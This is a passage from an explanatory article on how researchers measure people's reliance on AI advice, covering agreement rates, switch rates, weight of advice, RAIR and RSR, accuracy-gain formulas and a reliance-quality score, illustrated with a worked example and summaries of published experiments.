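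The figures for the two radiological tasks are less certain than they appear in the table. The X-ray figure is based on only 84 pairs of decisions, from seven doctors who each judged 12 X-rays. The overall index of 0.00 for MRI scans conflicts with Campagner and colleagues' own results for subgroups of the radiologists, which range from 0.03 to 0.18. The true overall figure is probably a little above zero. Even the highest subgroup figure is below the 0.27 for X-rays, so the two tasks probably do differ.

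The X-ray experiment also shows that people don't always keep answers that the AI confirms. Doctors changed 24% of their diagnoses, but only 19% of diagnoses changed to match the AI's. Each diagnosis was either fracture or no fracture, so in the other 5% the doctor must have abandoned a diagnosis that the AI shared. Both the agreement rate and the influence index subtract these changes from the changes towards the AI, so they understate how many answers changed.

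The influence index requires a first answer, and it includes changes that a second look alone would have produced. In the endoscopy experiment, for example, clinicians watched each clip a second time when they saw the AI's markings. The index also depends on how common each answer is. If agreement rises by 3 percentage points, the index is 0.06 when chance agreement is 50% but 0.30 when it is 90%, so an index of 0.30 doesn't mean that the AI changed 30% of decisions. Comparing these four experiments is still reasonable, because the index is about twice the rise in agreement in all of them.

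A high index isn't necessarily good either, because it counts changes towards wrong advice as well as right advice. Doctors with low confidence had the highest index in the X-ray experiment, 0.46, but slightly more of their changes were for the worse than for the better.

### Accepting wrong advice

Researchers often measure over-reliance by how frequently people's final answers match the assistant's when it is wrong. This rate also counts wrong answers that people reached on their own. On two-option questions, a person who is right 60% of the time and never looks at the advice would still be counted as accepting 40% of the wrong advice.

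The assistant in the worked example is wrong on 10 questions, and the woman ends with its answer on 7 of them. A researcher who saw only her final answers would report that she accepted 70% of the wrong advice. But she had already chosen the wrong answer herself on 4 of those 7 questions, so the advice misled her on only 3.

The share of wrong advice that people accept falls when they learn more about the subject, even if they treat advice exactly as before, and it rises when the questions get harder. An expert who is right 90% of the time and ignores the assistant would be counted as accepting 10% of its wrong advice, which looks like good judgement about when to distrust it.

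Shared errors make the problem worse, because they raise this baseline. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases. People's own judgements differed from the AI's wrong answer in 13% of all cases, so in about 10% they made the same mistake independently. This means they agreed with a little over 40% of the AI's errors without seeing its advice. Showing them the advice reduced their accuracy on the AI's errors by only about 5 percentage points, but a researcher who counted every accepted error as over-reliance would have reported a rate of nearly 50%.

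*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) avoids this by not counting a case as reliance when the participant's first answer already matches the advice, but the method requires every participant to give a first answer.

### Using an unaided comparison group

Researchers who don't want people to answer twice can use a comparison group to estimate how often people agree with the assistant before seeing its advice. They randomly assign some participants to answer the same questions without the assistant, then count how often these answers match the advice the others received.

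Suppose the participants are all like the woman in the worked example. The unaided group agrees with the assistant on 58% of questions, compared with 88% for the group with advice. The difference, 30 percentage points, is the share of answers that the advice changed. Dividing it by the 42% of questions on which the unaided group disagreed with the assistant gives the switch rate, 71%.

The same calculation works for wrong advice. The unaided group's answers match it on 40% of the questions and the advised group's answers on 70%, so the advice misled people on 30% of these questions. Since 60% of the unaided answers were right, people gave up half of their right answers, just as the woman gave up 3 of her 6.

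The correction works only if both groups answer the same questions. Researchers must also calculate a separate baseline for the questions where the advice is wrong, because people may be less accurate on those. The correction also gives only an average. If the advice made some people more likely to choose the assistant's answer and others less likely, the two effects would partly cancel out.

### What random assignment can rescue

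Many experiments neither record people's first answers nor include an unaided group. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured reliance by agreement. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two options each, along with responses from an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were right, half included an explanation, and half included links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations of these features once, randomly assigned to the questions.

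| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with Theta about 76% of the time, averaged over all eight kinds. If an assistant is right on a random half of two-option questions, someone who ignored it would agree with it 50% of the time, no matter how much she knew. So if people kept the answers that Theta confirmed, they switched to its answer in about half of the cases where they initially disagreed with it.

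The separate figures for right and wrong answers have no such fixed baseline. In the first row, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong, but they may have been equally willing to follow its right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to their deliberate choice of questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly. If participants would have got 40% right alone, they would have matched 40% of Theta's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones without seeing them. A switch rate of 45% in both cases would then produce almost exactly the reported figures of 67% and 78%.

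Comparisons between rows are much safer. Because assignment was random, the questions were equally hard, on average, with and without an explanation, and initial agreement was the same, so subtracting one agreement rate from the other cancels it out. When Theta was right, adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 percentage points, so the explanation made people follow Theta more, even though nobody knows how much they relied on it in either case. When Theta was wrong, adding sources instead of an explanation lowered agreement by 10 points.

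The sizes of such differences are harder to compare. People can switch to the AI's answer only where they first disagreed with it, so the difference in agreement equals the difference in switch rates multiplied by the rate of initial disagreement. Explanations raised agreement by 11 points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones, which makes the first effect look more than twice as large. If unaided accuracy was 40%, the switch rate rose by about 18 and 12 points, respectively.

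Even a sound comparison doesn't show why people agreed. Participants could also find the answer in the linked sources, and they opened at least one link in about a quarter of the responses that included links. Someone who agrees with Theta after reading a linked page that confirms its answer may be relying on the page rather than on Theta.

Differences in agreement are much weaker evidence without random assignment. In the fact-checking experiment that Sun describes, people chose which claims to check, so they may have agreed with the AI less when they used the evidence only because they already agreed with it less on those claims. When they did not use the evidence, they reported drawing on their own knowledge 27% of the time, so the AI may have had little influence on some of their agreement on those claims.

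## Counting how often advice changes an answer

Researchers can remove initial agreement from the count by having people answer before they see the advice. They then look only at the questions where the first answer and the advice differ:

switch rate = switches to the advice / initial disagreements

The woman in the worked example has a switch rate of 30/42, or 71%, and the sceptical expert's is 50%. His agreement rate was higher than hers, but his lower switch rate correctly shows that he is less willing to take the assistant's advice.

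### Numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Psychologists measure how far they move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a man guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, the assistant's estimate is 600 km, and he settles on 450 km. His weight of advice is 50/200, or 0.25. It would have been 0 if he had kept his estimate and 1 if he had adopted the assistant's.

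If his first guess had also been 600 km, the formula would divide by zero. No value would make sense, because keeping his own estimate and adopting the advice would be the same thing. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, which compares how people with and without schizophrenia take advice, had to exclude 2.33% of answers for this reason. When the first guess is close to the advice, a small change can also produce a large value. Someone who moves from 598 km to 610 km after advice of 600 km has a weight of advice of 6.

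*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with about 17,000 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards neutrally described advisers and 48% towards those whose description suggested good advice. When two independent estimates are equally accurate, it is usually best to average them, which means moving halfway, a weight of 0.5. By that standard, people under-rely on advisers who are as good as they are. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, the average weight was 0.51 after the researchers removed cases that would have required dividing by zero. Participants moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not doing so made their own more accurate.

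*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites a warning by the psychologists Soll and Larrick that an average weight can conceal very different behaviour. An average of 0.3 could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way, or that people adopt the advice outright in three cases out of ten and ignore it in the rest. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) avoids averages by counting any positive weight as reliance, but this treats the man who moved from 400 km to 450 km the same as someone who moved all the way to 600 km.

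### Correct and wrong advice

The switch rate combines disagreements in which the assistant is right with those in which it is wrong. People may treat the two kinds differently, and the proportion of each depends on how good the assistant is. Suppose the woman adopts 75% of the correct advice that contradicts her and 50% of the wrong advice that does, whichever assistant she uses.

| Assistant's accuracy | Only the assistant right | Only the woman right | Switches | Switch rate |
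|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 6 | 27 + 3 | 71% |
| 70% | 28 | 18 | 21 + 9 | 65% |
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 15 + 15 | 60% |

Her switch rate falls from 71% to 60% although she treats advice the same way throughout. The rate is an average of 75%, her rate when the advice is correct, and 50%, her rate when it is wrong, weighted by how many disagreements there are of each kind. The advice is correct in 86% of her disagreements with the best assistant, but in only 40% with the worst. (The number of switches is the same in every row only because of the figures in this example.) Her own skill also affects the rate. If she got 90% of the questions right alone and used the best assistant, she would face nine disagreements of each kind, and her switch rate would be 63%.

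The solution is to report two rates. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, use a pair that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which people switch to the advice, out of those where they were wrong at first and the advice is right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which people keep their answer, out of those where they were right at first and the advice is wrong.

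RAIR is the uptake of correct advice, and RSR is one minus the uptake of wrong advice. In the worked example, RAIR is 27/36, or 75%, and RSR is 3/6, or 50%. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR.

Neither rate means much without the other. Someone who switched in a random 60% of disagreements would have a RAIR of about 60% and an RSR of about 40%, and someone who always switched would have 100% and 0%. Both pairs add up to 100%. A total above 100% means people follow correct advice more often than wrong advice.

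Two groups can have similar pooled switch rates but differ in how well they resist wrong advice, as the logic-question experiment by He and colleagues shows. People who underestimated their own scores switched about as often as people who judged them correctly (50% against 53%). Their RAIR was also similar (65% against 58%), but they were much better at holding on to right answers, with an RSR of 67% against 41%. Part of this gap may come from how He and colleagues formed the groups. They compared each person's guess at their score with their actual score after the advice. Resisting wrong advice raises the actual score, which makes a person more likely to count as having underestimated it.

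### A study of 46 physicians

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer of CORA, an assistant built on a language model, along with the passages it cited from medical guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or revised their own. Nobody told them whether CORA was right.

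| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 70.8% | 67.0 to 74.5% |
| Accuracy with CORA | 82.6% | 80.0 to 85.2% |
| RAIR | 64.3% (110 of 171) | 56.9 to 71.4% |
| RSR | 64.6% (31 of 48) | 51.0 to 78.4% |

Thirty-seven physicians became more accurate, eight stayed the same and one became less accurate. Together, they changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The accuracy figures show only the net gain of 87 correct answers, which would have been the same if the physicians had made 87 helpful changes and no harmful ones.

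The rise in accuracy is also a poor measure of how physicians handled wrong advice. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, and its wrong answers contradicted a right first answer in only 48 of the 736 decisions. The physicians' accuracy would have risen to 78.4% even if they had given in all 48 times, and to 84.9% if they had never given in. They gave in 17 times, or in more than a third of these cases.

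The small number of such cases also explains why the interval for RSR is so wide. An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, and RAIR had about 3.6 times as many cases as RSR, so its interval is a little over half as wide. To measure RSR as precisely as RAIR, Chanda and colleagues would have needed about 164 physicians instead of 46. A more accurate assistant gives wrong advice less often, which makes it harder to measure how people respond to that advice.

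RSR also differed greatly with how physicians rated the citations. When they judged that at least one passage supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%). When they saw no support, they kept it in 23 of 25 (92%). When CORA's advice was correct, physicians adopted it in 77% of cases where they saw support and 34% where they did not. These ratings don't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind, because physicians gave them after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have read the passages more generously.

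As Chanda and colleagues acknowledge, some physicians might have corrected their answers on a second look without CORA. In their study, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong in 44 decisions, and the physician did not end with the right answer in any of them. This suggests that such corrections were rare, but it is only a rough check, because those questions were probably harder and CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged further thought. A better check would be to have a group answer twice without any advice.

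### The same people with two different AIs

RAIR and RSR allow for how often an assistant is wrong, but they still depend on which mistakes it makes. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people worked with two AIs in turn to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers had trained one AI on equal numbers of patients with each disease and the other mostly on dengue patients, so that the second diagnosed dengue too often. They chose 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses from each AI to show participants, so both appeared to be right half the time.

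| AI | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on balanced data | 55% | 58% |
| Trained mostly on dengue | 12% | 75% |

The researchers suggest that people noticed the second AI's bias and stopped relying on it, even when it was right. But the participants had also read that dengue was very rare in Europe, so they had good reason to doubt any diagnosis of dengue. An AI that diagnoses dengue too often will get most dengue patients right, so dengue diagnoses probably made up much of its correct advice. The RAIR of 12% is therefore specific to these people, this AI and these patients. The same people had a RAIR more than four times as high with the other AI.

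This also limits what the calculation with three assistants can show. To isolate the effect of the assistant's accuracy, it held fixed how often the woman followed correct advice and how often she followed wrong advice. A real person who switched assistants might well change both.

### Does a first answer anchor people?

All these measures need a first answer, and giving one may change how people treat the advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, while the other had to record a provisional diagnosis first. The second group agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses when it disagreed.

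This is better evidence than the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, because Fogliato and colleagues counted agreement in the same way for both groups. But the result has several possible explanations. Recording a diagnosis may have made radiologists reluctant to change it, or seeing the AI's assessment immediately may have made the other group more likely to agree with it. The effort of going back over a finished X-ray may also have discouraged revisions. With only 19 radiologists, the two groups may also have differed in skill or habits.

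Other evidence on whether people become anchored to their first answer is mixed. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people whose first decision took twice as long were 18% less likely to switch when the AI disagreed. They may have become more attached to their answer or had better reasons for it. Fogliato and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with lay participants that compared similar workflows and detected no anchoring.

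People tend to give too much weight to their own judgement. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found this even when the adviser was as accurate as the participant, including in one experiment where participants were told how accurate both were. Anchoring is only one of the explanations that *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists for this tendency. Another is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's, which would make them discount advice even if they had never committed to a first answer.

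Researchers can weaken any anchoring by separating the two answers in time. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people classified the same images without advice in one session and with advice in another. This made them less likely to feel bound by an earlier answer. But people don't always give the same answer twice, so some answers would have differed between sessions even without the advice, and researchers can't tell which.

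Earlier advice may also influence a person's first answer. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, participants who worked with the AI that diagnosed dengue too often chose dengue more and more often as the experiment went on, even before they saw the advice on a new patient. They had apparently learned from the AI's earlier diagnoses. If earlier advice leads someone to a first answer that matches the new advice, the case counts as initial agreement, so the switch rate, RAIR and RSR all leave it out.

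### Questions the counts leave out

The questions on which a person and an assistant disagree are atypical. In the worked example, the woman is right on 60% of all questions but on only 6 of the 42 (14%) where the assistant disagrees with her. The sceptical expert is right in 9 of his 18 disagreements with it. Her switch rate is higher partly because the assistant's objections to her answers are more often justified.

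This selection can distort comparisons even in a randomised experiment. If researchers give one group a lesson before the first answer, that group may get the easier questions right and disagree with the assistant mainly on the harder ones. Its switch rate could then differ from the other group's even if both groups treat advice the same way. Comparing switch rates is fair if researchers instead show one group an explanation after the first answer, because both groups will have disagreed with the assistant on similar questions.

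The count excludes cases in which the assistant confirms the first answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) treated such advice as too uninformative to show. In a pilot test with ten students, none had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. But participants learned that advice would appear only when it contradicted them, so they could take its absence as confirmation.

An assistant's confirmation can matter even when the answer stays the same. A doctor who is unsure of her diagnosis might stop checking it because the assistant agrees. If she would otherwise have changed it, she has relied on the assistant in the strict sense, but none of the measures detects this. The agreement may also make her more confident or lead her to decide against a further test, and a count of changed answers would miss these effects too.

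People also occasionally change an answer that the advice agreed with. In the physician study, 23 answers changed from right to wrong, 17 of them after wrong advice. In the other 6 cases, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer. These changes may have been slips or second thoughts, and neither RAIR nor RSR includes them.

### Inferring switches without a first answer

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, built a statistical model to estimate how often advice changes people's answers when they see it before answering. The model estimates how likely a person would have been to answer correctly alone, and compares that with the answers she gave after seeing the advice.

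The arithmetic is the same as with an unaided comparison group. The woman in the worked example gets 60% of questions right alone. On the 90 questions where the assistant is right, she ends with 81 right answers, or 90%. The advice has therefore closed 30 of the 40 percentage points between her unaided accuracy and a perfect score:

uptake of correct advice = (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 75%

This is her RAIR, calculated without using her first answers. The calculation works because her errors and the assistant's are independent in this example, so she would also have got 60% of those 90 questions right on her own.

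Tejeda and colleagues make the estimate for each person and image. They asked 60 people to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, chair and aeroplane. Participants repeatedly saw 48 pictures with an AI's advice and then 16 without it. The model uses the answers without advice to estimate each person's ability and each picture's difficulty. It uses these estimates to predict how likely the person was to recognise the picture alone and how confident they would have been. It then finds the switching probabilities that best explain the answers given with advice. These probabilities can vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and which of three AIs, of differing accuracy, gave the advice.

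To check the results, Tejeda and colleagues had another 75 people answer before they saw the advice, and counted their switches directly. As before, people switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate overall, though the exact rates differed somewhat. Accuracy with help was also similar, at 57%, 62% and 68% for the three AIs when people saw the advice at once and 56%, 61% and 65% when they answered first. If giving a first answer anchored people in this task, it did not make them noticeably less accurate.

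The model assumes that people always keep an answer the AI confirms, and that people who answer wrongly on their own are equally likely to pick any of the 15 wrong categories, although a blurred dog presumably looks more like a bear than a chair. It also assumes that, for given levels of their own and the AI's confidence, people are equally likely to switch whether the advice is right or wrong. It therefore can't show whether people recognise bad advice by anything other than those confidence levels, which is a large part of what researchers want to learn from RAIR and RSR.

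Tejeda and colleagues also told participants the correct answer after every picture, which most users of an assistant never learn. The model still requires unaided answers from the same people on the same pictures, so a company that only has records of people using its assistant would first have to persuade some of them to work without it.

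## How the accuracy gain depends on the assistant's own accuracy

The accuracy gain often matters most to a hospital or a company because it measures whether people's answers improve. Researchers can calculate it with either experimental design if they know the correct answers and have some unaided answers for comparison. But a person's gain depends on both how good the advice is and how she uses it.

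### A formula for the gain

Advice can correct a person's answer only on the questions that she gets wrong and the assistant gets right. Let *B* be their share of all questions. It can mislead her only on the questions that she gets right and the assistant gets wrong. Let *H* be the share of those. If she adopts correct advice at a rate *s+* (her RAIR) and wrong advice at a rate *s−* (one minus her RSR), her accuracy gain *G* is

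G = (B × s+) − (H × s−)

In the worked example, *B* is 0.36 and *H* is 0.06, so the gain is (0.36 × 0.75) − (0.06 × 0.50), or 24 percentage points. Berger and colleagues use an equivalent formula for final accuracy, but they also assume that the person and the AI make independent errors.

The questions that both get right count towards the assistant's accuracy, *a*, and towards the person's unaided accuracy, *h*. They cancel when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves

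B − H = a − h

If she switches at the same rate *s* whether the advice is right or wrong, her gain is therefore *s*(*a* − *h*). Someone who is right 60% of the time alone and adopts the answer of a 90% accurate assistant in a random half of their disagreements gains 15 percentage points, even if she can't tell good advice from bad.

The overlap between this person's errors and the assistant's does not affect her accuracy gain. It has a small effect for the woman in the worked example, who is more selective. She would gain 22.5 points if all 10 of the assistant's errors fell on questions she also gets wrong, and 25 if they all fell on questions she gets right.

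The formula assumes that people keep every answer the assistant confirms, which was nearly true of the physicians Chanda and colleagues studied. The formula gives a gain of 12.6 points for these physicians, but their actual gain was 11.8 because they abandoned six right answers that the assistant had confirmed.

With more than two options, a person and an assistant can disagree even when both are wrong. If she then switches to the assistant's answer, her agreement rate goes up and her accuracy stays the same, so the formula still holds. It fails if the disagreement makes her think again and choose a third option, which might be right.

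The formula implies that nobody can gain on questions that the assistant gets wrong. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, examined this in two datasets. In the first, 1,621 people received fixed advice with explanations, and on every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. In the second, 667 people discussed multiple-choice questions with a language model, and they improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone. The formula fits fixed advice much better than conversation, where what the model writes depends on what the person asks, so there is no single piece of advice to accept or reject.

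### One person with three assistants

The woman's accuracy gain, like her switch rate, differs across the three assistants, although her uptake stays at 75% for correct advice and 50% for wrong advice.

| Assistant's accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Answers changed | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 3 | 30 | 24 points |
| 70% | 21 | 9 | 30 | 12 points |
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 30 | 0 points |

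The advice changes 30 of her answers in every row, so in the strict sense she relies on all three assistants equally. A researcher who saw only the gains might think she made excellent use of the first and ignored the third. Similarly, if her employer replaced the 70% assistant with the 90% one in the same month that it ran a course on using AI, her gain would double, and the employer might attribute the increase to the course.

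Although she is right 60% of the time alone, she would still gain slightly from an assistant that was right 55% of the time, because she adopts correct advice more readily than wrong advice. Someone who adopted correct and wrong advice at the same rate would lose accuracy with any assistant less accurate than she is.

Real people may not treat all three assistants alike. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people tended to over-rely on highly accurate AI and under-rely on less accurate AI. The gains measured for two assistants can therefore differ partly because their advice differs and partly because people respond to it differently.

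The change in behaviour can outweigh the change in accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people who worked with an AI that was right 55% of the time reached 78% accuracy, while people who worked with one of the 66% accurate AIs reached only 67%. The AIs also differed in how well their stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and people did better when the separation was clear. Useful confidence figures can raise *s+* and lower *s−* in the formula.

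A better assistant can also make people less accurate, according to the model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In the model, a worker adds the AI's evidence to her own without noticing that they overlap. Suppose she is right 76% of the time alone, and the AI's evidence consists entirely of things she has already considered. When the AI is barely better than chance, its evidence is too weak to change her mind, and her accuracy stays at 76%. When the AI's accuracy rises to 66%, its evidence is strong enough to sway her, but she is counting part of what she knows twice, so her accuracy falls to just under 75%. A gain formula with fixed uptake would have predicted an improvement.

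Advice may also affect how much work people do themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a rational person who sees the advice and then decides how much effort to spend collecting more information. The advice may leave her confident enough to skip checks that would have improved her decision by more than the advice did. Her decision is then worse than it would have been without the AI, although she has saved effort. An answer-first experiment could miss this loss, because people do their own work before the advice arrives.

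### When copying scores better than judgement

Two hypothetical people each get 60% of the questions right alone. One copies every answer the assistant gives. The other is never misled by wrong advice but adopts only half of the correct advice that contradicts her own answer.

| Assistant's accuracy | Gain from copying everything | Gain from adopting half the correct advice and no wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
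| 90% | 30 points | 18 points |
| 70% | 10 points | 14 points |
| 50% | −10 points | 10 points |

With the best assistant, the copier gains far more than the cautious person, although she has shown no judgement. The assistant alone is right on 36 questions and the person alone on 6, so resisting all the wrong advice saves at most 6 points, while rejecting half of the correct advice loses 18. The cautious person would have to adopt 83% of the correct advice to match the copier.

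The order reverses with the other two assistants, and the two people would tie with one that was right 75% of the time. An experiment that ranks people by their accuracy gain can therefore reverse the ranking by using a different assistant. Riedl and Weidmann make a similar point about the dataset with fixed advice. People differed in how readily they deferred to the AI, on some tasks nearly as much as they differed in their own judgement. Their accuracy with the AI reflected both, so it should change with the AI's error rate.

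Copying can be sensible. When the woman and the 90% assistant disagree, the assistant is right 86% of the time (36 of 42), so she does best to switch unless she has particular grounds for thinking her own answer is more likely to be right. Guo and colleagues describe the decision similarly: a person has to infer the probability that the AI is right, and then decide whether following it is worthwhile.

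One of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed comes close to this situation. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. They were poor at telling good advice from bad, but they could have done much better by taking more of the advice. Copying all of it would have raised their accuracy by 36 percentage points.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a person who either accepts a recommendation or spends effort solving the problem herself. Suppose a right decision earns one unit, a wrong one loses one unit, and the effort of solving the problem subtracts half a unit. Even someone who would always find the right answer should then accept any recommendation that is at least 75% likely to be right. A researcher would record some of those decisions as over-reliance.

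Copying the assistant is harder to justify when the person's job is to catch its errors. If a hospital asks a doctor to check a program's readings, it gains nothing when she copies them, even if copying raises her own accuracy by 30 points. The hospital would do better to compare her final accuracy with the program's 90%. She could have reached 96% by adopting all of the program's correct advice and none of its wrong advice.

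Someone who copies the assistant's answers is also vulnerable if the assistant gets worse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's advice dropped partway through. People's performance fell sharply, then partly recovered as they adapted. A large accuracy gain measured before the drop could not have shown how well people would cope with it.

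### The same accuracy from opposite behaviour

Schoeffer and colleagues work out what we can infer from final accuracy when people see the advice before answering. They consider two-option questions and start from adherence (the share of recommendations a person follows), which is the same as the agreement rate.

Take their example of an assistant that is right on 7 of 10 questions. A person who follows all its recommendations is right on 7, and one who rejects them all is right on 3. A person who follows exactly 7 may be right on all 10, if she rejects the three wrong recommendations. She may also be right on only 4, if the three she rejects were correct. In general, if adherence is *A* and the assistant's accuracy is *a*,

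highest possible accuracy = 1 − |A − a|

lowest possible accuracy = |A + a − 1|

where the bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. (The paper gives the same limits as three separate cases.) Someone who can't tell right from wrong recommendations lands in between. If she follows a random 70% of this assistant's recommendations, she can expect to be right 58% of the time.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with some of the same authors, contains a slip in these limits. For an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 90% of the time, it gives the person's accuracy as between 43.3% and 77.7%. But someone who rejects only 10% of the recommendations can end up at most 10 percentage points below or above the AI, so the correct range is 56.7% to 76.7%.

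The same accuracy can likewise result from many levels of adherence. With the 70% assistant, a person who is right 70% of the time may have followed between 40% and 100% of its recommendations. To be more accurate than the assistant, she must follow more than 40% of them. With a 90% assistant, she must follow more than 80%, however good her judgement is.

Schoeffer and colleagues then imagine two interventions, such as two kinds of explanation, that both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60% with the assistant that is right 70% of the time. The table shows what people do with 100 recommendations, 70 right and 30 wrong.

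| | Adherence | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50% | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| First intervention | 30% | 30 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 60% |
| Second intervention | 90% | 60 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 60% |

After the first intervention, people reject all the wrong advice, along with much of the right advice. After the second, they accept all the wrong advice. A researcher who compared only people's accuracy would call the two interventions equally effective. On two-option questions, people's accuracy, their adherence and the assistant's accuracy determine every other value in the table, so a researcher who also knew the adherence could calculate the rest.

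*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the second pattern. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications, with explanations for all three.

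The second group was more accurate than the first, at 66.9% against 61.8%. Its members followed 77.4% of the right advice, compared with 67.8% in the first group, but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. Since right advice was three times as common, following more of it added about 7 points to accuracy, while following more wrong advice subtracted about 2. The drop in rejections is less certain than the rise in following, because each person saw only about four wrong verdicts. Even so, nothing suggests that the extra information helped people recognise the AI's errors. With an AI that was right half the time, the same changes in behaviour would have left accuracy almost unchanged.

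Accuracy can also stay about the same while reliance changes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often, and much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. Overall accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### A score for the quality of reliance

To go with adherence, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score for the quality of reliance, *Q*. It places a person's final accuracy within the range that was possible at her level of adherence:

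Q = (final accuracy − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

*Q* is 0 at the bottom of the range and 1 at the top. In the imagined experiment, *Q* starts at 0.5, rises to 1 after the first intervention and falls to 0 after the second, so it distinguishes two results that accuracy alone could not.

The assistant's accuracy affects *Q* because it appears in both limits of the range of possible final accuracy. Suppose people follow 70% of the recommendations and are right 76% of the time. With a 70% accurate assistant, the range is 40% to 100%, and *Q* is 0.60. With a 90% accurate assistant, the range is 60% to 80%, and *Q* is 0.80. The paper states, however, that *Q* depends only on adherence and final accuracy and "is not influenced by the AI accuracy", and therefore recommends it for comparing experiments that used different AIs.

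*Q* also changes with the assistant's accuracy, even when a person treats advice the same way. The woman who adopts 75% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice has a *Q* of 0.30 with the 90% assistant and 0.56 with the 70% one, so she scores almost twice as well with the less accurate assistant.

This happens because *Q* measures different things at different levels of adherence. The woman follows 88% of the recommendations from the assistant that is 90% accurate. When adherence is slightly below the assistant's accuracy, as it is here, *Q* is the share of wrong advice that a person rejects, and she rejects 3 pieces out of 10. She follows 84% of the recommendations from the assistant that is 70% accurate. Her adherence is now above the assistant's accuracy, so *Q* is the share of her rejections that were justified, which is 9 out of 16.

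This affects the comparison that Schoeffer and colleagues make between two earlier experiments. They report a *Q* of 0.29 for one group in the first experiment, where the AI was right 67% of the time, and 0.53 for a group in the second, where it was right 57% of the time. They suggest that the tasks or the participants' backgrounds may explain the difference. But adherence exceeded the AI's accuracy in both groups, and in that case someone who can't tell good advice from bad has an expected *Q* of one minus the AI's accuracy, which is 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second. The difference in the AIs' accuracy therefore accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.24 difference in *Q*. The second group still did better, since it scored above its chance level and the first group scored slightly below its own.

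*Q* is more useful for comparing groups that worked with the same assistant at similar levels of adherence. Even then, it doesn't include unaided accuracy. If an expert and the assistant each get 90% of the questions right alone and their errors are independent, the expert has a *Q* of 0.90 even if he ignores the assistant.

### Experts and near-perfect assistants

People who already know most of the answers have little to gain from an assistant. If the expert used the 90% accurate assistant, it could correct him on only 9 questions in 100 and could mislead him on another 9. If he adopted correct advice 75% of the time and wrong advice 50% of the time, as the woman did, he would gain about 2 points, compared with her 24.

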